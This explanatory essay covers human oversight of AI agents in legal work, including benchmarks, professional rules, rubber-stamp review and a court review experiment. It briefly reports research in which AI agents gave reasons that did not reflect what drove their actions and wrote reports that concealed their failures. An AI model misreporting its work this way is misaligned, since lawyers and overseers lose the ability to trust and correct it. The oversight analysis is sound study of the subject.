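# Human oversight of AI agents in legal work: the final human decision, accountability and client privacy

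## Legal AI agents and the duties of the lawyers who use them

A legal AI agent is software that carries out legal work, such as researching a question or drafting a contract, over several steps and with little prompting from a person. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Developers add software that lets the model search databases, open files, write documents and sometimes send email. Law firms and company legal departments use these agents for research, drafting, document review and client intake, and some courts use them too. Usually, a human must make the final decision. This final human arbiter is a lawyer who reviews the agent's work and then uses, changes or rejects it.

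### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A simple chatbot answers a question in a single pass, using the text of the question and what the model learned in training. It may hallucinate, meaning that it presents false content as fact, such as a court case that never took place. It may also describe a law that a legislature has changed since the training ended. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a January 2026 survey of research systems and commercial products, gives both problems as reasons for the move to agents.

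An agent adds planning, memory and tools to the model. It splits a large task into smaller ones, keeps earlier results for use in later steps, and operates programs such as a case-law search engine. With a search tool, the agent can use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which it fetches documents and then answers from them, so that a reader can compare the answer with its source.

*LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent holds a context, C, which contains the instruction and what it has gathered so far. At each step it performs an action, a, on that context and gets an output, y, so that y = a(C). The action can be reasoning, using a tool or reviewing earlier steps. A second operation then updates the context with the output, and the loop repeats until it meets a stopping condition.

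In a chain of AI agents, each output feeds the next step. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* points out that a later agent may treat an earlier error as fact and act on it irreversibly before any human has reviewed the whole chain.

A person can enter this loop in two ways. Zhao and colleagues include human feedback among the things an agent can access through its tool interface, so the agent consults a person when its own reasoning leads it to. They treat mandatory approval separately, as a constraint on execution that the agent cannot bypass. The difference matters in a law office because an agent instructed to ask a lawyer when it is unsure may never conclude that it is unsure, whereas a filing system that requires a lawyer's password will stop every time.

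### One motion, from instruction to filing

Suppose a company is sued for breach of contract, and its lawyer wants a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case early because the complaint states no valid claim. Human control begins when the lawyer writes an instruction for the agent and chooses which of the client's files the agent may open.

The agent then makes a plan: read the complaint and the contract, list the claims, find the governing law, search for cases, write a draft and check it. The lawyer can correct the plan at this point, for example if the client would rather settle than win on a technical point.

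Next, the agent searches a case-law database and stores the opinions that look useful so that it can pull passages from them later. A lawyer could also review the list of authorities at this stage, before the agent builds an argument on them. If nobody does, the agent goes straight on to the draft. Many systems then have the model check its own text for contradictions or gaps.

The lawyer who receives the draft can read it for plausibility in minutes. Verifying each statement against its primary source takes longer, because the lawyer has to open every cited opinion and check whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

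The last step is filing the motion. An agent that can operate the court's electronic filing system or the lawyer's email account can send it without the lawyer. Lander & Rogers, an Australian law firm, advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and not rely only on instructions, since even careful instructions do little if the agent can still send the motion. A firm can withhold the filing tool or require approval before the agent uses it. The lawyer can correct or withdraw the motion after filing, but the judge and the opposing side will already have it.

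Lander & Rogers also want organisations to be able to reconstruct what data the agent used, which rules it applied, what it did and who approved it. Without such a record, called an audit trail, a firm that reviewed the motion carefully would have trouble proving it.

### What legal agents do at the end of 2026

Liu and colleagues sort the field into legal research, litigation, compliance, advice and transactions, and office work. Their list of products includes agents that review and redline contracts, monitor regulatory changes, answer clients' phone calls and schedule consultations. They acknowledge that their survey relies mainly on vendors' own material for commercial products, so the list is better evidence of what companies sell than of how well the products work.

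CoCounsel is an established product from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, whose *Ethical requirements* describes how the system reviews documents before a company acquisition. The attorney chooses either a word-by-word reading of every document or a broader analysis of trends across a larger set. The attorney also names the concepts that matter, such as "change of control" (a clause that takes effect when a company gets a new owner), and decides which documents the system may open. CoCounsel then returns its findings with footnotes that link to the exact place in the source. Thomson Reuters presents the links as both a means of verification and an audit trail. They make checking quicker, but the document gives no figures on how often attorneys follow them.

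Mixus, a younger company, works through email. In Stanford CodeX's *Email-Based AI Agents for Law Firms* (2026), its co-founder Elliot Katz describes email-based agents with "built-in firm-level oversight". He says several of the twenty largest American law firms are customers.

In May 2026, Harvey, which sells agents to law firms, released a public test of agents' legal work. *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes tasks modeled on how large firms assign work. Each task gives the agent an instruction and a client matter with its documents, and the agent must hand over a work product for review. Vals AI, a testing company that runs the benchmark, gives the agent six tools for finding, reading and changing files and running commands, along with skills for Word, PowerPoint and Excel documents. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (Artificial Analysis,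 2026) describes a separate version with 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas, in which an agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion.

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which Vals AI published in October 2026, applies the same strict standard to legal research. Practising American attorneys wrote 413 research questions, each with a model answer, a list of authorities and a set of criteria, about nine on average, that a correct answer must satisfy. Thirteen models worked on the questions as agents, with web search, case-law search and tools for reading and storing what they found. An answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion and its citations checked out.

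The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, got 42.9% of the questions fully right, at about three dollars per question, and the weakest got 12.6%. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.8 fell to 8.7%, which suggests that most of its success came from finding and reading the law rather than remembering it. Taking more turns did not reliably improve results. One model averaged nearly a hundred turns per question and got only 15.5% right.

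With partial credit, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available marks, so its typical wrong answer was mostly right but incomplete. Across all models, answers missed at least one of the most heavily weighted criteria on 29.5% of questions. In a further 4.3% of runs, the answer met every criterion but contained a citation whose link was invalid or led to something other than the authority claimed. A largely correct answer gives a reviewing lawyer few outward signs of where the problem is.

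The figures are limited to thirteen models released between February and June 2026. The questions have objective answers, so they do not test strategy, negotiation or client counselling. Another language model graded the answers, though it agreed with the majority of three attorneys on 87.4% of individual criteria, while the attorneys agreed with one another on 83.4%. The agents also worked alone. Drozdov and colleagues leave two topics to future research: how agents work with a human in the loop, and whether they know when to defer to one.

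### Levels of human involvement

Writers on agents use "human-in-the-loop" for several different arrangements. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* applies the term to any system in which people give guidance, correct errors or make final decisions, so the human need not have the last word. *Spotlight on agentic AI*, from the British law firm Bristows, reserves it for systems that must stop for a person's approval at defined checkpoints, triggered by certain types of action or set thresholds. The narrower meaning is the useful one for legal work. In the example of the motion, the agent would wait for the lawyer's approval before filing.

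Human-on-the-loop means that the system works by itself while a person monitors it and handles the cases it refers to them, or "escalates". For example, an intake agent may book consultations by itself and escalate unusual callers to a paralegal. Under full autonomy, nobody approves or monitors individual cases, so people learn of an error only from its consequences or a later audit.

A single AI agent can work under different levels of human oversight. It may search case law autonomously, sort documents under human supervision, and stop for approval before it emails anyone. Bloomberg Government's *Use Agentic AI Thoughtfully for Greatest Benefit in Legal Ops* therefore advises legal departments not to rely on how a system is labeled, but to ask whether the agent only suggests actions or can carry them out without approval, and whether a human can intervene before something irreversible happens.

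Stanford researchers developed a different scale, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises. It runs from H1, where the agent handles a task alone, to H5, where it cannot function without continuous human involvement. Workers most often wanted the middle level, an equal partnership, which was the dominant preference in 43.2% of the occupations studied. The scale measures how much human help a task needs, not who has authority to stop the agent. A lawyer can contribute a great deal to a draft without having that authority.

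The glossary in AI for Law and Finance's *How to Design an AI Agent* defines human-in-the-loop as human approval of each significant action before the agent takes it, and recommends it for high-stakes and irreversible actions. According to the glossary, this gives the most oversight but limits how much work gets done. A firm that buys an agent to save time therefore has an ongoing reason to require fewer approvals.

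### The lawyer's duties

Lawyers' professional duties apply under any arrangement for using AI agents. In the United States, each state sets these duties by adopting the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules of Professional Conduct with its own changes. Solicitors in England and Wales have broadly similar duties under their regulator's codes.

The duty of competence requires the legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that a matter reasonably needs. The ABA's commentary extends this to the benefits and risks of relevant technology, and the State Bar of California has issued guidance on generative AI.

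Lawyers must not reveal information about a client's matter without the client's informed consent, subject to some exceptions, and must make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access to it. This duty of confidentiality is broader than attorney-client privilege, which protects certain communications from disclosure in litigation.

Under the duty of candour to the court, a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a judge, and must correct any material false statement they have already made. This duty applies as soon as a lawyer learns that a motion they filed cites an invented case.

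Model Rule 5.1 covers the supervisory duties of partners and managers, and Rule 5.3 covers the supervision of help from people who are not lawyers. Thomson Reuters reads the two rules as covering AI as well as human assistants and concludes that lawyers must keep a human in the loop. Applying the rules to AI is sensible, but requiring a human in the loop goes further than the rules, which require reasonable efforts to make sure that the assistant's conduct fits the lawyer's obligations. They do not prescribe a checkpoint or define an adequate check. Thomson Reuters sells a product built around human checkpoints, so it has an interest in the stricter reading.

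### The claim that a final human arbiter secures privacy and accountability

Liu and colleagues list human-in-the-loop design among the remedies for the accountability and ethical risks of language models, alongside self-checking by the model and cross-examination between several agents. They write that this design makes the human the final arbiter, "ensuring data privacy control and ultimate legal accountability". They make this claim in one sentence and cite two sources for it.

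*Rethinking Human* (Ma and Mandal, 2025), an essay from CodeX, Stanford's centre for law and computing, discusses how lawyers and agents might work together on a corporate merger. Ma and Mandal observe that the aims of a deal change along the way, for instance when a patent dispute comes to light during negotiations, and they expect an agent with a fixed plan to misjudge what the client now wants. They propose that the lawyer and agent talk during initial planning, before each major milestone and whenever important new information arrives. They draw on Collaborative Gym, a Stanford study in which agents that collaborated with users achieved better results on the users' tasks.

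The essay is about the quality of the work and doesn't discuss data privacy or legal accountability. Ma and Mandal want the lawyer involved throughout the deal, not just as a final arbiter. A lawyer who only approves the finished product would miss most of the moments they consider important.

The other source is a chapter on governing AI agents by Jillian Bommarito, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, part of their book *Agentic AI in Law and Finance*. AI for Law and Finance, the project behind the book, summarises the chapter as proposing that the amount of oversight match the risk of each system. The chapter is closer to the subject, but a proposal for how much oversight to require is weak support for the statement that oversight ensures a result. Matching oversight to risk also implies that some systems will get less of it. The book is itself a product of human review. Katz told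 Molander, in *Chicago-Kent Professor Daniel Martin Katz Co-Authors New Book*, that he and his co-authors wrote it "in conjunction with AI" and had to rewrite some of what the agent produced.

Elsewhere in the survey, Liu and colleagues are more cautious, calling the fit between agents and professional responsibility rules underexplored, especially where agents act autonomously or deal directly with clients. They recommend that policymakers establish accountability mechanisms, such as requiring human lawyers to sign off on an agent's work. If accountability still depends on rules that don't yet exist, a human in the loop is not enough to ensure it.

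The privacy part of the claim has less support. Liu and colleagues do not explain how the final arbiter would control client data. In the motion example, it is hard to see how the final decision could give the lawyer that control, because the agent opened the client's files at the start and the lawyer's decision came at the end.

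## What counts as a real final decision rather than a rubber stamp

The final human arbiter must be free to use, change or reject an agent's work. If an associate may correct the wording of a motion but may not stop it from being filed, the arbiter is whoever can stop it. The arbiter's decision must also come last. If the agent can revise the motion after the lawyer approves it, the agent determines what the court receives.

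Rubber-stamping means approving work without a check that could have changed the outcome. A rubber stamp and a careful decision both result in a finished document with a lawyer's name on it, so the difference is what the lawyer did before approving it.

### Five acts behind one approval

A lawyer who has "approved" a motion to dismiss may have signed it, read it, verified it, decided on it or supervised its production.

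A lawyer who signs a document takes responsibility for it. In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure treats the signature as certifying that the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry. But signing takes a second, and the judge cannot tell from the signature whether the lawyer made that inquiry.

A reviewer who reads a draft only for plausibility will catch a contradiction between two pages or the wrong client's name, but will miss an invented case cited in the correct format because it looks like a real one. Checking the draft against primary sources lets the reviewer catch invented cases and altered quotations, but not relevant material that the draft leaves out.

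Deciding means choosing between available courses of action, such as whether to file the motion at all, which defence to lead with, or whether to concede a weak point. A lawyer who receives one polished draft an hour before the deadline can do little except accept it or ask for more time.

Supervising an agent means choosing which tasks it may do, which tools it has and who checks its work. A managing partner can do this well without reading the motion or opening any other file. Similarly, a paralegal can verify every citation without having the authority to make the final decision.

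People confuse these acts partly because those who add a human to an automated process rarely explain what the human is for. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine possible roles. The human may correct the system's mistakes, take over when it fails, give reasons for its decisions, protect the dignity of the people it affects, or bear the blame. The human may also slow the process, link the system to its users, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or just serve as evidence that someone has addressed the risk. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop play this last, "stand-in" role.

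A bare signature can fill the stand-in and blame-bearing roles, but it cannot correct anything. Crootof and colleagues also mention lawyers, doctors and fighter pilots among the professions that argue for keeping their own members involved, so self-interest may partly explain the legal profession's insistence on a human final decision.

Lawyers tend to say they would not delegate verification or decisions. In *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) interviewed 22 legal professionals with an average of 16.5 years in the profession. Many would not hand over final legal writing even if AI could produce a strong draft, and others insisted on human review before submission. Some wanted to set goals and weigh a client's competing priorities themselves. One regarded sharing findings with a client or counterparty as a strategic act, even when the facts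 are correct. A few were open to delegating any task as long as a human oversaw it.

These statements describe the principles of a small group, whose practice may differ under time pressure. Fifteen of the 22 participants said they rely on skimming often or very often when reading long documents, and one participant called skimming "an invitation to [make] mistakes".

### The argument that the last word gives control

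The belief that a final arbiter controls an agent's work rests on four premises:

1. Everything that matters passes before the lawyer.
2. The lawyer can tell good work from bad.
3. The lawyer will take the trouble to do so.
4. The lawyer can change the result before it does harm.

Review should catch any serious error when all of these conditions hold, but a lawyer acting in good faith can still approve an error if even one of them fails.

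The hardest of these conditions to maintain with agents is that the lawyer sees everything. Suppose the agent preparing the motion chooses its own search terms, opens forty opinions and keeps eight. The lawyer sees only those eight. If one of the other thirty-two contained a better argument, or a different search would have found a case that defeats the motion, the lawyer could not tell from the draft. A participant in the interviews by Swoopes and colleagues made the same complaint about AI summaries: "I don't know what got left out".

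Stephens (2026) argues in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* that a lawyer who checks only the final product may miss errors in the intermediate steps, while a lawyer who retraces every step does the work by hand and gains nothing from the agent. Stephens works for Steno, a company that sells technology to litigators, and so has an interest in lighter duties for lawyers, but the dilemma doesn't depend on that interest.

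A partner who asks a junior for research doesn't read the cases the junior rejected either, but can ask why a line of cases is missing and expect an answer from the person who made the choice. An agent's answer is less dependable. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what drove their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. They suggest comparing the agent's account with the raw log of its actions. For the motion, a list of the searches and of the opinions the agent opened but didn't use would recover much of the missing information. Somebody would still have to read the list, and Mitchell and colleagues describe such records as long, dense and scattered across components.

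A real final decision also requires the lawyer to tell good work from bad. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collects evidence from many fields that people discount accurate recommendations and follow inaccurate ones. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Explanations often fail to help, and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation. Green also points out the difficulty of asking people to do quality control on an algorithm that an organisation adopted because it outperforms people.

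This evidence applies only partly to legal work. Much of it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, where the person overseeing the tool cannot look up the answer as a lawyer can look up a case. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) contrasts the lawyer with an airline pilot, who has to rely on automation without inspecting its output first. The premise is therefore fairly safe for statements that have a primary source. It is weaker for questions such as whether an analogy is persuasive or whether the draft makes the best available argument. Even for predictions, the record is mixed. Green cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

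Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who delegate a task to an agent gradually lose the skill they need to judge the result, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, but answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This is a position paper, and most of its evidence comes from fields outside law, such as software development and medicine. Lawyers who sometimes do research without an agent would be less exposed to this loss of skill.

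*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites interviews in which 85% of public defenders doubted that AI can reliably verify research output. This figure measures their trust in AI, not the accuracy of current systems.

Whether a lawyer reviews an agent's work carefully depends partly on boredom. Users of agents approve one request after another and can reach a point where they stop paying close attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue." Green reviews studies finding that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify.

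Lawyers have stronger reasons to be careful than most users, since they could lose money, clients or their licence over a false filing. But they are sanctioned only if someone discovers the error, and they are tempted to approve quickly at every review. Mitchell and colleagues propose safeguards that rely less on willpower. Reviewers could record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. The firm could plant known errors in drafts, or watch for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. It could also assign reviews to people who don't benefit when the work is approved, though a sole practitioner cannot do that. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the metrics instead of doing the job.

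The remaining premise is that the lawyer can change the result before it does harm. This is false if the agent can file by itself, but restricting its filing tool solves that. It is harder to ensure that the lawyer has enough authority within the firm to refuse. Suppose an associate receives the draft at eleven at night, for a midnight deadline, from a partner who has already promised it to the client. The associate can formally refuse but has strong reasons not to. Some harm also happens before any final decision, such as when an agent sends a client's document to an outside service during its research.

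### A test for real control

Each premise gives a condition that a firm can check. The lawyer needs information about what the agent did and left out, where that affects the result. The lawyer also needs the competence to recognise a bad result, enough time to look for one, and the authority to change or stop the work before it takes effect. Crootof and colleagues give nearly the same list when they argue that it may be legitimate to hold a human responsible if that person has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision.

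A lawyer who meets all these conditions is able to exercise control but can still press "approve" without looking. The test must therefore also require that the lawyer made a check that could have changed the outcome.

A lawyer had real control over a kind of error, such as an invented case or an overlooked defence, if the lawyer's check would probably have revealed any such error in the agent's work and the lawyer would then have changed or rejected the work. Lawyers can have this control over some kinds of error but not others, so the same approval can be a real decision about the citations and a rubber stamp on the strategy.

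The lawyer's rate of disagreement with the agent is a poor substitute for this test. Green reports that some European and British guidance treats a decision as solely automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too often. But a careful lawyer with an excellent agent might approve 98 out of 100 drafts unchanged, while a careless one might alter a few words in each. Encouraging people to override more often doesn't solve the problem either, because they frequently override correct recommendations. Planted errors are a better measure because they show what a reviewer does with a bad draft.

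Lawmakers have partly developed such a test. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict only decisions that a machine makes alone, so even nominal human involvement avoids the restriction, at least on the letter of the law. Fourteen emphasize human discretion. Only seven call for "meaningful" human input, and their descriptions of it are broadly similar: the reviewer can disagree with the system, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information without depending on the system's advice. These criteria correspond roughly to authority, competence and information. None of the seven defines "meaningful", and Green finds no standard in them for judging whether a particular review qualifies.

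The Wisconsin Supreme Court used a different test in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a tool which may never alter a decision has no purpose. The court's test would also be useless for an agent that researches and writes a whole motion, because the motion would have been different without it. A more informative question is what the lawyer would have done if the agent's work had been faulty.

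Human reviewers can have real control over errors and still produce poor results overall. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system that Michigan used to accuse people of unemployment fraud. A later audit found that 93% of its fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer took part. Human review may not explain the whole gap, since the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Even if it does, nearly half of the accusations that reviewers let through were false. After a class action, Michigan agreed to involve a human in every fraud determination.

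Policymakers fall into what Crootof and colleagues call the "MABA-MABA trap" when they add a human to supply an ability that a machine lacks, but overlook the new problems that arise when the two work together. The name comes from old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

### Three hard cases

A partner who approves a motion based only on the agent's summary makes a real decision about the motion's general direction but rubber-stamps its facts and authorities. The partner has the authority to stop the filing and probably knows the law better than anyone else in the firm, but has no independent information to check the summary against. If the agent misread a clause in the contract, its summary will probably contain the same misreading. The partner can still notice a problem that is apparent from the summary itself, such as an argument the client has ruled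 out.

It helps somewhat to fade the less important words of a document but leave them on the page, so that readers can see what the software has played down. Swoopes and colleagues showed their participants a tool that does this. Of those who compared it with AI summaries, ten preferred the tool and four preferred the summaries. One participant called the tool "totally useless" because a lawyer has to read every word, yet preferred the summaries. The partner could also make the final decision by relying on an associate who has verified the full draft. This works if the partner knows what the associate examined and the associate is free to send the draft back.

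Suppose a lawyer opens every cited opinion and confirms that it supports the sentence citing it, but never asks which arguments the agent discarded. This lawyer is more careful than many and can catch invented or misdescribed cases, but not omissions. Omissions may well be the larger risk. In the legal research benchmark by Drozdov and colleagues, answers missed an important point far more often than they failed on a citation alone. An omission can also breach a duty, because Model Rule 3.3 requires lawyers to disclose controlling authority directly against their client if the other side has not done so.

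Asking the agent what it considered and dropped would help, though its account of itself may be unreliable. It would be safer for the lawyer, before opening the draft, to write down the two or three arguments they expect to find in it. If one is missing, the lawyer has a specific question to pursue. Writing the list takes a few minutes, and Green regards this sort of preliminary decision as a promising way to improve human review.

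The last case is a reviewer with 300 approvals a day. In eight hours without a break, that allows 96 seconds for each. Whether this is enough depends on the request. Confirming that an appointment reminder is going to the right client may take ten seconds, and that approval is still a real decision. Deciding whether a long email chain is privileged takes much longer. If each item needed ten minutes, the day's approvals would take 50 hours, so even a competent reviewer with the necessary authority could not review them all properly.

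A reviewer in that position has responsibility without control. Crootof and colleagues call such a person a "liability sponge", a term they borrow from Madeleine Elish and Tim Hwang. The person who set the workload had more influence over the errors than the reviewer did. The firm can reduce the number of approvals, or let the agent finish a related group of actions and present them together. It can also stop calling the arrangement individual approval and have the reviewer examine a sample. Sampling protects any single client less than a proper check would, but the firm at least knows which items nobody has looked at.

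Green would require a government agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify it in writing, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and obtain public approval. A law firm has no equivalent of public approval, but it could still test its reviewers with planted errors before relying on them, and keep an agent off tasks where the reviewers miss too many.

### What the professional rules demand

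The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the most detailed American guidance on lawyers' use of agents. The bar's trustees approved it in May 2026. It replaced a 2023 version and covers agents at the request of the state's Supreme Court. Under the guidance, competence requires lawyers to keep control of strategic decisions and of the final exercise of professional judgment, as well as to find and remove hallucinations. Lawyers also remain responsible for reviewing and approving "all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings".

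The rule on court filings is the strictest. A lawyer must review and approve every document before it goes to a court, and must not let an AI system file documents, communicate with the court or make representations on the lawyer's behalf. In other areas, the more the system can do by itself, the more the lawyer must do to keep professional judgment with a human. The guidance also bases the duty to supervise an agent on the lawyer's own competence, so the duty doesn't depend on treating software as a nonlawyer assistant under Rule 5.3.

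By this test, the guidance is strong on authority, because an agent that cannot file has to wait for a person, and on competence, because lawyers must understand how the system retrieves material, how it commonly fails and when it can act unprompted. It also recognises that early choices matter, warning that an agent that prioritises issues may shape strategy in place of the lawyer. A lawyer who only verifies citations falls short of the guidance. But it leaves unclear whether "all outputs" includes the searches an agent ran and the cases it rejected. It also sets no limit on how many approvals one lawyer may give in a day, so the reviewer with 300 approvals might technically comply.

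The California Supreme Court also directed the State Bar to consider putting the guidance's principles into the professional rules. Stephens quotes a draft comment to the competence rule that would require lawyers to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output". The wording changed after a first round of public comments. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), whose second comment round closed on August 6, would require lawyers to exercise professional judgment about every aspect of using the technology, including its inputs and outputs. The express duty to verify applies to cited authorities.

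The revision greatly weakens Stephens's dilemma, because a lawyer can exercise judgment about an intermediate step by deciding, for good reasons, not to audit it. But the proposal now gives lawyers less help in deciding when skipping an audit is acceptable.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, lets the depth of review vary with the tool and the task. Under the opinion, a tool designed for legal practice, or one that performs a discrete task such as generating ideas, "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer's past experience with it gives a reasonable basis for relying on its results. Mississippi's bar repeated the passage word for word in its Opinion No. 267. An article in the National Law Review calls this guidance simply wrong.

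The criticism is well founded. Most of a lawyer's experience with a tool comes from times when nothing seemed wrong, including any when an error went unnoticed. Lawyers who have not verified a tool's past output therefore cannot use that experience to justify checking less. The tool may also have changed since the lawyer formed an opinion of it, which is why California's guidance requires periodic reassessment. A lawyer also cannot infer how often a product makes mistakes from the fact that it was designed for lawyers.

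*From Process to Evidence* defends flexibility better than the opinion's own wording does. It argues that verification should be proportionate to the tool and the task, but that neither evidence about AI in general nor evidence about the same tool on a different task is enough reason to trust the tool. On this view, comparing a tool's summaries of fifty leases with the leases themselves gives a lawyer some basis for a lighter check of the next summary, but none for a lighter check of the tool's case-law research.

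*From Process to Evidence* treats verification as mandatory where a lawyer can check a result independently, as with citations. Where checking is burdensome, it gives the lawyer five options. The lawyer can decline the task, do it without the tool, or use the tool only for parts that are tested and checkable. The lawyer can also verify everything despite the burden, or verify what is verifiable, accept the remaining risk and certify the work. Relying on the tool with no verification or review is never permissible.

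This defence works for tasks where the lawyer has tested the tool and a mistake would be easy to correct. Brainstorming is the clearest example, because the lawyer must develop and check any idea before using it. The defence does not protect a lawyer who files a brief with unread citations because the product has a good reputation, although a lawyer could easily take the passage in Opinion 512 to mean that it does.

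Partial verification is the most uncomfortable of the five options because lawyers certify work they know they have only partly checked. It may satisfy their professional duties and still expose them to liability. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), an ethics opinion that covers agents, finds that AI creates no new duties and that lawyers remain fully responsible for their work with or without it. A lawyer who checks half of a document is therefore equally responsible for the unchecked half.

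## What experiments show about people checking AI legal work

A lawyer who reviews an AI's decisions can correct its mistakes, but can also change right answers to wrong ones. Whether the review improves accuracy depends on how often the lawyer does each and how accurate the AI was to begin with.

### When review improves a yes-or-no decision

Suppose an AI sorts emails into privileged and not privileged, and a lawyer reviews every decision. The AI is right with probability a. The lawyer's catch rate, c, is the share of the AI's errors that the lawyer corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of the AI's correct answers that the lawyer changes.

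A decision can come out right in two ways. Either the AI was right and the lawyer left the answer alone, which has probability a(1 − f), or the AI was wrong and the lawyer corrected it, which has probability (1 − a)c. The joint accuracy of the AI and the lawyer is the sum:

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Review helps only if this sum is greater than a, the AI's accuracy without a reviewer. That happens when (1 − a)c is greater than af, or, after rearranging, when

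c/f > a/(1 − a)

In other words, the lawyer has to correct more answers than they spoil.

If an AI is right 80% of the time, a lawyer's review raises accuracy only when the share of the AI's errors the lawyer corrects is more than 4 times (0.80/0.20) the share of its correct answers the lawyer wrongly overrides. For a lawyer who corrects 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 10% of the correct answers, the ratio is 6. In 100 decisions, that lawyer would correct 12 of the AI's 20 errors and spoil 8 of its 80 correct answers, raising accuracy from 80% to 84%.

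If the AI is right 95% of the time, a lawyer's checking improves accuracy only if the share of errors corrected is more than 19 times the share of correct answers spoiled. In 100 answers, a lawyer who corrects 60% of errors and spoils 10% of correct answers would fix 3 of the 5 errors but spoil 9 or 10 of the 95 correct answers, lowering accuracy from 95% to 88.5%. To improve accuracy, that lawyer would have to spoil less than about 3% of the correct answers. Even a lawyer who caught every error would have to spoil fewer than one correct answer in 19.

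More accurate AI therefore makes it harder for reviewers to improve the results, because they have fewer errors to correct and more right answers that they could change to wrong ones. A firm can ease the problem by sending its lawyers only the decisions that the AI is most likely to get wrong, since more of those need correcting.

The condition doesn't account for the fact that some errors often do more harm than others. Disclosing a privileged email to the other side, for example, usually does more harm than withholding an ordinary one. If an uncorrected error does ten times as much harm as a false override, the ratio needed at 95% accuracy drops from 19 to 1.9, and a review that lowers raw accuracy may still be worth having.

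The condition also fits some kinds of legal work better than others. *From Process to Evidence* contrasts software that sorts a fixed set of documents, where researchers can count the errors, with a generated brief, which is a single piece of writing rather than a sample from a larger set. A lawyer may also notice a bad argument in a brief and replace it with another bad one, which can't happen when the only choice is yes or no.

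Researchers outside law measure the same two rates under other names. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept (1 − c) and underreliance as the share of its right answers that they reject (f). Participants saw an AI model's recommendations and predicted people's incomes and whether defendants would reoffend. Adding an analysis written by a language model did not significantly change overreliance, underreliance or accuracy.

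### Debt cases in Los Angeles

The most informative experiment on legal review concerns default judgments, in which a court rules for the plaintiff because the defendant never responded. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review as many as 30,000 requests for such judgments in debt cases each year and spend about four minutes on each. Defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt cases, so the staff are often the only people who check the claim.

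Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first checked how well the court's existing review worked. They took 188 default judgments in cases brought by companies that buy unpaid debts. Three law students, trained by a practising lawyer, independently examined each file, and the majority view settled each point. Major defects, such as a claim filed after the legal time limit, should have prevented judgment in 4% of the cases. In another 10%, the award should have been smaller, and 32% contained errors that the plaintiff should have had to correct before judgment. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests that the researchers drew at random, although six had major defects.

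The Default Assistant runs on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. For each legal requirement, it fetches a few pages from the case file and copies the relevant quotations and tables. The software then looks for each passage in the original file and discards any it cannot find. The model uses the remaining passages to write a recommendation of "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with links to the highlighted passages. The assistant follows a fixed sequence instead of planning its own steps, so it is simpler than most agents that law firms buy.

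The researchers recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training, which they had designed with one of the court's attorneys. They then randomly split the students into two groups in separate rooms, and only one group saw the assistant's recommendations. Each student reviewed up to 12 cases, with a limit of ten minutes per case. If a student ran out of time, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied.

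On the average requirement, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time, saving about 13 seconds. In an earlier version, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, released in May 2026 and based on slightly more cases, the accuracy gain was 4.9 points and the time saving was the same. The table shows the later accuracy figures, from 204 evaluations in each group. The last column applies the condition above to the AI's accuracy.

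| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI | c/f needed to improve on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.88 | about 7 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.95 | about 16 |
| Debtor's address | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.92 | about 8 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | about 12 |
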